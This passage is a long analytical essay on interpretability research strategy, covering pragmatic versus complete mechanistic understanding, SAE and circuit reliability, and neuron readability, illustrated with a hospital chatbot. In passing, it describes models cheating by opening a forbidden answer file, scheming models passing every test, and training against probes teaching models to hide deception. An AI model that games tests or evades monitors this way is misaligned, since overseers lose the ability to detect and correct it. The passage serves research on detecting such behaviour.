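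A second safeguard adds less the more its failures overlap with those of the first. Suppose a program that reads a medical model's reasoning misses 20 per cent of hazardous answers, and a probe misses 30 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss 6 per cent of hazardous answers (0.2 × 0.3). If the probe misses every hazardous answer that the program misses, the combination still misses 20 per cent. A second safeguard also adds false alarms. If each safeguard independently flags 10 per cent of harmless answers, together they flag 19 per cent.

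Nanda argues that interpretability can supply evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods. This is plausible because a probe doesn't depend on the model's written output. But a probe and another safeguard could still fail on the same unusual patient, so a hospital would have to measure how often they fail together.

### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, who had defended basic science against Segerie, objected to the new strategy in a comment on the Google DeepMind post. He thinks it is almost impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and they might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would be useful within ten years. Ngo expects that asking researchers to justify their work by its likely impact will steer them away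 from deep questions.

The team concedes that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. They want some researchers to keep doing it, but they believe curiosity already attracts more people to it than the results justify, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably pick a practical one. They also point out that it is easy to recommend persevering with a great idea once everyone knows which ideas were great. However, they find it hard to tell how many people work on complete reverse-engineering, which weakens the claim that the field has too many.

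Ngo also complained that AI safety researchers seemed to have "given up" on solving the fundamental problem and settled for small improvements. He later clarified that he mainly meant other parts of the field, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than those. The team answers "Maybe?" to the charge of giving up, because it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering but still aims to make AGI go well.

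Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people believe such steps can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

Ngo distinguished engineering from science. He thought engineers might make a model safe, but that this would involve luck, while a good scientific approach should let people know in advance that it will work. Shah thought methods such as monitoring written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, but he accepted that people might not know beforehand that these methods would work.

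This disagreement matters for high-stakes decisions because anyone who releases a model or puts it on a hospital ward has to judge the risk beforehand. Shah's approach can lower the risk without providing an estimate of how much remains. Ngo's would be more useful for these decisions if it succeeded, but research aimed at deep understanding has not yet provided that estimate either.

### Lindsey's looser approach

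Jack Lindsey leads a team of five at Anthropic that is guided more by curiosity. The team starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries whatever seems promising, including features, probes, steering and prefilled answers, until it works out what is going on. Lindsey thinks objective tasks are useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

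A project led by Christina Lu and supervised by Lindsey began with the vague question of what "the Assistant" is, meaning the helpful character a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a definite goal, the researchers noticed that the first principal component, the direction along which their data varied most, seemed to correspond to how strongly the model was playing this character. This gave them their first practical question, which was whether holding the model at a high value along this direction would make it harder to manipulate without making it less capable. Google DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a task from the beginning.

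Lindsey's approach also led to the steering that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The steering work began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was talking to real users. Researchers have a good reason not to optimise for the final result in a case like this. If they kept adjusting the steering until the model misbehaved, they could no longer treat the misbehaviour as evidence of how it acts outside tests.

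Google DeepMind's team attributes Lindsey's success partly to good judgement about which leads to follow and partly to early access to models that nobody else has examined. Most researchers don't have this access, so the team still recommends time limits to them.

### When a task stops tracking the goal

Proxy tasks can mislead even careful researchers. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a collection of such lies but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. Similarly, language models did well on medical licensing exams but later missed diagnoses in real intensive-care cases.

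The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, test the method on different data, and replace the task when it stops being informative. This is sensible, but it relies on researchers to think of the relevant difference between the task and the goal. The team has found one in the Anthropic exercise where groups searched a model for a planted flaw. The groups received training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good text search could solve much of the problem. Text search might not work on a model whose hidden goal had a less obvious source.

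One commenter worried that prefill attacks may work well on today's ordinary models only because these models do not guard against them. The commenter suggested training a model organism to recognize the attack, then testing both prefilling and internal methods on it. A defender of the team's approach replied that model organisms can test a narrow prediction like this, but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would reveal much about real models. Researchers might instead be studying quirks of the artificial training.

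### Results without understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, argues that task-driven interpretability combines the disadvantages of two other strategies. Researchers still do the extra work of using a model's internals, but they compete with black-box methods that avoid this work. The post predicts that, over time, they will keep the projects that beat simple baselines and drop those that would have taught them how models work. It recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving the result.

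Its main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description, so an NLA gives little insight into mechanisms. Its descriptions also contain false claims, which make it risky as a safety monitor.

The team had partly answered this objection in advance by distinguishing projects that contribute a method from projects that contribute understanding. A new method has to beat the baselines, but an explanation mainly has to make a correct prediction that isn't obvious, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user.

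However, the shutdown project shows why the objection has some merit. The researchers stopped as soon as prompting had answered their question, and learned almost nothing about how Gemini weighs conflicting instructions internally. This was efficient, but if everyone worked this way, the field might have few methods for studying model internals ready when prompting and written reasoning fail. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 reply to both camps, agrees with the pragmatists that research needs to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but argues that both camps are missing something.

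A hospital that only wants to flag likely errors has less reason to worry about this than a research funder does.

### What it implies for medicine

Google DeepMind uses tasks on current models only to find out which methods might work on future ones. It distinguishes this from applied interpretability, where a present-day use, such as monitoring a model for misuse, is the goal itself. The team still values applied projects for their practical lessons.

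Detecting dangerous drug advice in a hospital's chatbot would count as applied interpretability. The team expects prompting to fail on more advanced models, so it might keep working on a method that performs worse than prompting today. A hospital has no such reason to pay for the weaker method. A probe that works only on this year's model would interest the team less, but it could protect patients until the next update.

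Hospitals can also test what they care about more directly, because their patients and their model already exist and they don't need a stand-in for some future system. They may still be tempted to measure something convenient, such as the number of answers a detector flags, instead of the number of harmful errors that reach patients.

The advice to start with simple methods applies with little change. If a chatbot overlooks allergies, the hospital could first add a clear instruction to the prompt and a separate allergy check, and count the errors that remain. It could then have a second model read the chatbot's written reasoning, and train a probe if it has access to the activations. It would make sense to pay for SAEs, and for physicians to label their features, only if serious errors still got through.

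## The case for aiming at complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks the field should keep pursuing the goal that Nanda's team gave up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he argues for trying to understand neural networks completely, which he calls ambitious mechanistic interpretability. He was speaking for himself, not OpenAI. He accepts that complete understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefit is large enough to justify trying.

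### Why a working fix may not be enough

Gao compares testing a model from the outside with debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, but together they can still leave the programmer confused or even misled. A debugger shows the program's internal state while it runs, and programmers who start using one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would similarly help with hypotheses that are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming (pretending to cooperate while it pursues a hidden goal). Amodei thinks the debate about deceptive AI is polarised because of the same difficulty, since nobody can catch a model in the act of thinking deceitful thoughts and people are left arguing about theory.

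In the Gemini shutdown case, researchers needed only to change the prompt and observe the model's behaviour to tell confusion from self-preservation. But a scheming model that recognised the experiment could have behaved well under every prompt, in which case the researchers would have learned little.

Gao's other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from today's. Developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares them to someone who toggles settings in broken software until it runs again. If developers understood why a method works, they would have a better idea of which changes might break it. For example, if a supplier trains a hospital's chatbot to stop overlooking allergies and the errors disappear in testing, the hospital still doesn't know whether the next update will bring them back.

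### Two measures of understanding

Nanda's team lost interest in improving the scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because nobody knew what score an SAE would need to be useful. Gao nevertheless thinks researchers can measure progress towards complete understanding, and proposes two kinds of measure.

The measure he calls feature quality tests whether people can describe a feature correctly. Researchers write down when they think the feature activates, predict its activations from that description alone, and replace the real activations with the predicted ones as the model runs. If the model performs as well as before, the description captured what mattered about the feature for the model's performance. Suppose the description says a feature responds to drug allergies. The predicted value would be high for "allergic to penicillin" and near zero for "takes penicillin daily". If the feature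 actually responds to any mention of penicillin, the second prediction would be wrong and the model's output might get worse.

Tests of circuit faithfulness check whether the components in a proposed circuit are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers alter whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the behaviour persists. Gao prefers causal scrubbing, a strict test of this kind.

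Gao admits that the strongest measures researchers can think of give every existing method a score of "precisely zero". Researchers therefore use weaker measures, and he hopes they will move to stricter ones as their methods improve. This creates an incentive problem, because a paper with a more rigorous circuit may look no more impressive than an earlier paper with a less rigorous one. Gao wants the field to value rigour more.

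By the strictest standards, nobody has produced a complete and rigorous explanation of a model, so a hospital that wants one for its own model cannot get it. This is less discouraging for researchers, who can still use a weaker test to find out which of two methods is better.

### Simpler circuits in specially built models

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with a 2022 circuit that explains how GPT-2 Small identifies an indirect object. For instance, the model completes "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to" with "Anna". The circuit contains over two dozen attention heads, the separate units inside attention blocks. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has more than 1,500 channels. It leaves the feed-forward blocks unexplained.

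OpenAI's newer method, circuit sparsity, trains models from scratch to favour circuits with few parts. Gao reports that about half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in these models. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully with a day's work.

The test of these circuits was also slightly stricter. Both teams used mean ablation, which replaces the activation of each component outside the circuit with its average. The 2022 team averaged over examples of the task, which leaves some information in place, since every example has two names and someone giving something away. OpenAI averaged over the model's general training text, which removes most of that information, so the circuit has to perform more of the task itself.

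The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI designed the new models to be understood, while the 2022 team had to explain a model that already existed. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models. He also says that random neurons and connections from a sparse model are not nearly as interpretable as those in the selected circuits. The results therefore show that people can build small models in which some behaviours are easy to explain, but not yet that anyone can explain a whole model, even a small one.

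Gao next aims to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He concedes that circuit sparsity cannot itself scale to the largest models, but he expects small models to reveal recurring patterns that would make larger ones easier to explain. Anthropic's circuit tracing already works on much larger models, though less rigorously.

### Can anyone understand a whole model?

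A commenter on Gao's post objected that Gao had not made clear what complete understanding means. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because a model holds too much detail for anyone to keep in mind, as Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue.

Some questions about a single behavior require knowledge of the whole model. Suppose a hospital asks whether a penicillin allergy will always stop its chatbot from recommending amoxicillin. An investigator could find the circuit that handles allergies, but would also have to show that no other structure anywhere in the model can override it.

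Researchers could instead aim for answers that are not certain but are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter is less hopeful about this than before, because models compensate for removed components and some attention heads work against the answer that other heads support. Nanda's team also lists the first of these obstacles. The commenter also asked why anyone would call this weaker goal ambitious, since it sounds like pragmatic interpretability.

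The objection seems right about complete understanding, and it adds to Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about the length of explanations. Answering even a yes-or-no question can require knowledge of the whole model if the answer has to hold for every input. The commenter still wants most of this research to continue, because it may create new abilities and is more likely to apply to very different future systems. The disagreement may therefore be more about the goal than about what researchers should do next.

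Another commenter, a mathematician, wondered whether researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of the data but none that covers all of it. A hospital could then have one explanation for how its model prescribes antibiotics to adults and another for children. This would be useful, but someone would have to check which explanation applies to a new patient, and perhaps none would apply to an unusual patient.

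### Signals that a model learns to hide

A defender of Gao's position argued that pragmatic methods are limited too, because many of them find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. For example, developers might train a model until a probe no longer detects deception. The training could remove the deception, but it could also teach the model to deceive in ways the probe misses. Using the signal only to choose between methods would slow this but might not prevent it. Another participant warned that an advanced model might in effect encrypt its thoughts and pass every test.

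Goodfire has already tried training on such signals. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's article for TIME, describes an experiment in which the company gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise cheating during training, and says this sharply reduced it. In early tests, the technique also reduced medical-image models' reliance on misleading clues. The models were about 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems.

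In the puzzle experiment, researchers can count how often a model opens the file to check whether the training removed the cheating or only hid it from the probe. They have no such check for a hidden intention that has not yet affected behaviour.

Gao's defender expects a complete understanding to be harder to evade, because researchers could correct a problem at its source. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it, and training against a detailed explanation might also change the mechanism it describes. The defender considers a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Amodei's estimate for a reliable "MRI" was five to ten years from 2025.

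### Are neurons readable after all?

Complete understanding would be much easier if individual neurons had clear meanings. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that most do. He had helped develop the case for superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but he now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the evidence.

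Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that a neuron can mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to an article in the Hindustan Times, it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

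People are good at finding a common theme in a list. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that the theme might be things made in Italy. The example is meant to show that an apparent jumble can have a hidden logic, but it also shows how easily someone could invent a logic that the network doesn't use. A label such as "V shape" becomes convincing when it predicts a neuron's response to images that nobody considered when choosing the label.

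Cammarata's experiments with the rest of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with more recent design improvements, without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had many mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has separate neurons for different kinds.

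He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letter pair "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it mixed unrelated concepts.

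If Cammarata is right, the history of superposition gives some reason to doubt Gao's hope that small models will teach lessons about larger ones. Researchers studied an early network, drew a general conclusion about neurons from it, and spent years building tools such as SAEs partly because of that conclusion.

### What the percentages measure

Cammarata's figures for language models attracted the most attention. They seem to show an enormous improvement since 2023, when he worked on an OpenAI project to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. But the figures use different standards:

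| Model and year | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short description predicts over half of the variation in the neuron's activations | 1.7% of about 307,000 neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of 500 sampled neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One pole of the neuron has one main job | About 90% of poles |

The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains the 2023 result. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and only 5,203 of them met the standard. A neuron could fail because it had several meanings, because GPT-4 missed its meaning, or because GPT-4's description was too loose to predict how strongly the neuron activated. The 2026 standard requires only that a neuron have one main meaning, and Cammarata applied it with the help of modern AI tools. A neuron for Titanic stories could meet the new standard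 and fail the old one. The figure for Qwen3-32B also comes from a different model and counts poles, so a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations are treated separately.

The 70 per cent figure depends much more on the choice of standard than on sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way with 500 neurons. Cammarata writes that the share for Qwen3-32B depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. The Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations looked unrelated until he noticed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text. He calls the audit preliminary and included a single number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

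IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The blog thezvi, which collected reactions, also warns against comparing the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures directly. It quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI employees outside the field were ecstatic while interpretability researchers, including Gao, were much calmer.

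Nanda also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that a partial account of each neuron doesn't guarantee a complete picture of the model. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Most pairs probably don't interact in an important way, but researchers would still need a method for finding the ones that do, and a list of labels doesn't provide it.

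### The technical paper and a related study

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues), on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90 per cent figure. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its average prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that researchers can concentrate on strong activations, although the average could hide a large effect on a few unusual texts.

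The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It also predicted the neuron's strong activations word by word. Using these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be undone.
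- The descriptions enabled the agents to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are clearly better than asking whether a label seems to fit. The third is especially persuasive because the agents had to produce new texts instead of finding a theme in old ones. The comparison with random text is easier, since a description could pass it without distinguishing a concept from similar ones.

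The word-by-word test resembles Gao's feature-quality measure but is less demanding. It covers strong activations and repairs the damage from one neuron, whereas a complete explanation would have to replace all the neurons at once, and small errors in many descriptions could then add up.

Tigges and colleagues also make a more modest claim than the essay's title. They say that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the others, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. An auditor who read only the main label would miss the second role.

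Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme that examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't replicate Cammarata's figures, because the measure doesn't count neurons that contribute one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another.

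An example from Llama-3.1-8B shows why the choice of measure matters. One neuron activates for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by these inputs, it mixes computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is simply to make the word "John" more likely. An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

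### What a hospital or developer could use within a few years

OpenAI's sparse models are unlikely to help a hospital directly in the next few years, because an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1 is still a goal, and even GPT-1 could not do the work of a modern medical chatbot. Gao suggests the more practical option of building a sparse model that matches an existing model on one narrow kind of input. A supplier might do this for drug allergies and study the resulting circuit. The explanation would apply only to cases like those used to build it, so the hospital would still need to test the chatbot on other patients.

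Readable neurons could be useful sooner. Unlike SAE features, neurons are part of the model and stay the same from one audit to the next. That would partly meet buyers' demand for repeatable results, although two people could still label a neuron differently. Using neurons would also save the cost of training an SAE for every layer.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A hospital might therefore use neurons to detect a new hazard until it has enough labelled cases to train a classifier. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already have, so some neuron labels might still be accurate after a supplier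 updates the model, though someone would have to check which ones.

For a company deciding whether to release a model, the most relevant results concern hidden behaviour. Looking at neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on the model's wrong answers might conclude it was safe to release, even though someone could later recover the knowledge. Evidence from inside the model could change the release decision in this case, even if nobody understood the whole model.

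Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes a similar argument about the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Before release, OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model seemed "off", but they had no good way to investigate. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, thinks a debugger for models might have helped them find the cause. That is possible, but the testers' warning was also a reason to delay the release and run more behavioural tests.

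None of this would let a developer certify that a dangerous behaviour is absent. Cammarata's audit left 2 to 4 per cent of neuron poles unexplained, which would be 20,000 to 40,000 in a model with a million poles. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post, adds that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques work on leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. It also notes that researchers wanted to reverse-engineer models partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on a large collection of existing text are a start, but a hospital or developer would also need to know how well they work on inputs unlike any in that collection.

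## Whether the explanations are accurate

Researchers have to judge explanations of a language model's behaviour indirectly, because they have no known correct explanation to compare them with. The easiest way is to ask whether an explanation makes sense. For example, the texts that most activate a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature may all seem to be about drug allergies. Physicians may disagree about how to label such a feature. Even if they all agreed, this would be weak evidence that the model has a concept of drug allergy and uses it when it gives advice, because untrained networks also have features that are easy to label.

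### Readable features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These copies produce gibberish and contain no information about allergies.

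Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE with a common automatic method. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read some texts that activated a feature and wrote a label for it. It was then given texts with certain words marked, and used the label to judge whether those words had activated the feature. The researchers scored these judgments by AUROC. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The random networks did worse among the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores dropped to about chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so the method does not give everything a high score.

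The labels for the random networks could still be correct. A random network turns the word "penicillin" into the same list of numbers every time, so an SAE can find a feature that activates for it, and "mentions of penicillin" would be a correct label. But that label describes the text rather than anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used the entropy

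H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that activates only for "penicillin" has an entropy of zero. One that activates equally for "penicillin", "amoxicillin", "rash" and "hives" has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later features were more abstract. In the random networks it tended to stay low.

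The study therefore shows that a high average score for labels is not enough to establish that SAEs find something real in trained models. As Heap and colleagues say, it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real. The problem may also be worse for language than for other kinds of data. Another team found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Medical advice probably involves both features that are present in the text and features the model has to compute. Any network can pick up the word "allergic" from the patient's notes, but a model has to work out whether the allergy rules out the drug it is about to recommend.

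### Two dictionaries for one model

If a feature is a real part of a model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

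An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other. The researchers then compared the patterns that activate the two features and the patterns the features add back to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, 30 per cent were.

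Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some features without a counterpart still had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The nearest feature in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about short groups of characters inside longer words.

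An auditor who finds no feature for drug allergy can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, because a sparse autoencoder trained with a different random seed might have found one.

How stable the features are depends on how researchers train the SAE. Most of these SAEs kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more often. Earlier studies that used such SAEs on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries, found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Longer training also increased agreement, but larger dictionaries reduced it. This last result is discouraging, since Amodei thinks even the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were a small fraction of the total.

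Features that appeared in several SAEs had better labels on average, so it seems sensible to train several and give more weight to the features they share. But this agreement doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, since SAEs trained on a random network might also share a feature for "penicillin" because the word is in the text. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations and should not be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

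### Many circuits for one behaviour

Describing a circuit is a stronger claim than labeling a feature, because a circuit is supposed to show how components work together to produce an answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would single out one circuit. They used networks small enough to check every possible candidate.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also detect "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1" separately, and output 1 if either is true.

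The researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates, which gives 45,543 explanations of one tiny network. They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for each. They found both, with 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' steps and groups of neurons. These matches passed a strict causal test called an interchange intervention, in which researchers copy an activation from one input's run into another's and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most of the explanations were incompatible with one another, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them down to one.

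Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks and are trained to do far more, so it is hard to guess which effect would be stronger in them. The researchers also trained a somewhat bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

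Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. This seems fair, although nobody has shown that the problem persists on the same scale in language models, because checking every circuit in one is impossible.

### What interventions can establish

Researchers who want more than a plausible story usually test whether a component is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Barez and colleagues define the two scores as

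necessity = 1 − (performance with the component switched off / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything else switched off / normal performance

where "switched off" means that the researcher replaces the activations with reference values.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how these scores can mislead, restated here in medical terms. Suppose two components, A and B, each pass information about a penicillin allergy from the patient's notes to the answer, and the model avoids amoxicillin if either is active. Switching off A changes nothing because B still works, so A has a necessity of 0. But A is also enough on its own, so it has a sufficiency of 1. The same is true of B. A researcher could report a circuit that contains only A, only B or both, and all three would reproduce the model's advice perfectly.

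Another experiment can distinguish these circuits. If the researcher forces A on for a patient with no allergy, the model wrongly avoids amoxicillin. Under the circuit with only B, it would still recommend the drug, so that circuit is wrong. Forcing B on rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves only the circuit with both components.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the model. A developer who believed that only A produced an unwanted reaction to allergies might edit A to remove it, and find that B still produced it. The difference matters less for flagging likely errors, since any of the three circuits would predict the model's ordinary behaviour. In a real model, researchers do not know beforehand where the redundant routes are or which experiment would reveal them.

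Researchers can also test a label by using it to predict activations, as Gao proposes and as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. The most useful test inputs are ones that nobody looked at while writing the label. If the label "drug allergy" is accurate, the feature should activate for "came out in hives after amoxicillin", even though the word "allergy" does not appear. But two explanations can make the same predictions for every test input and different predictions for an unusual patient, so the test inputs need to include cases where their predictions differ.

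### The dead salmon

Amodei compares his goal for interpretability to an MRI scan, but analyses of brain scans can produce false findings. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures.

The researchers had tested many places at once without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests of a dead fish will produce about 50 false positives. At the same rate, if someone searched an SAE with 131,000 features for one that correlates with heart failure, about 6,500 would pass by chance.

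A standard correction for multiple tests solves this particular problem. The harder cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* are results that clearly beat chance but do not beat a random network. The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the model and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (1 + number of copies)

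With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the real model and about 0.31 if 30 do.

The paper applies this test to probes. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, although those on the later layers seemed to do somewhat better. A random network gives each word its own consistent pattern, so a probe can presumably learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews.

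Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Another experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word representations accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation before any layer had processed them. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than randomised layers, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what those representations contained.

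A probe for dangerous drug advice could fail this test and still be a good detector. But failing would suggest that the warning signs are in the words themselves, and would undermine any claim that the probe shows how the model thinks.

The paper recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should say what kind of claim they are making, report how uncertain the explanation is, compare it with random alternatives, and report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. The advice also applies to the task-driven researchers, because a method can appear to succeed on a practical task without relying on anything the model learned.

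The extra work doesn't have to take much time or compute. Researchers can shuffle the labels, or randomise one block of the model, without retraining anything, and 20 random copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. However, the paper calls passing such a test "a low bar". A model that has learned anything relevant will easily beat a random network, and beating it doesn't show which of several explanations is correct.

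### Explanations in sentences

Tools that put activations into words have an additional weakness. A language model writes the explanation, and language models produce fluent and sensible text even when they have little information.

Simpler tools can't make up a story because they produce only single tokens. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the model, applies the final step that normally turns activations into predictions, and lists the most likely tokens. This assumes that activations in the middle have the same format as those at the end. The newer Jacobian lens instead estimates how an activation tends to influence what the model writes later. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers. A single token can also be ambiguous. If the lens shows "photo", the model might be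 processing "photoperiodism" or a photograph.

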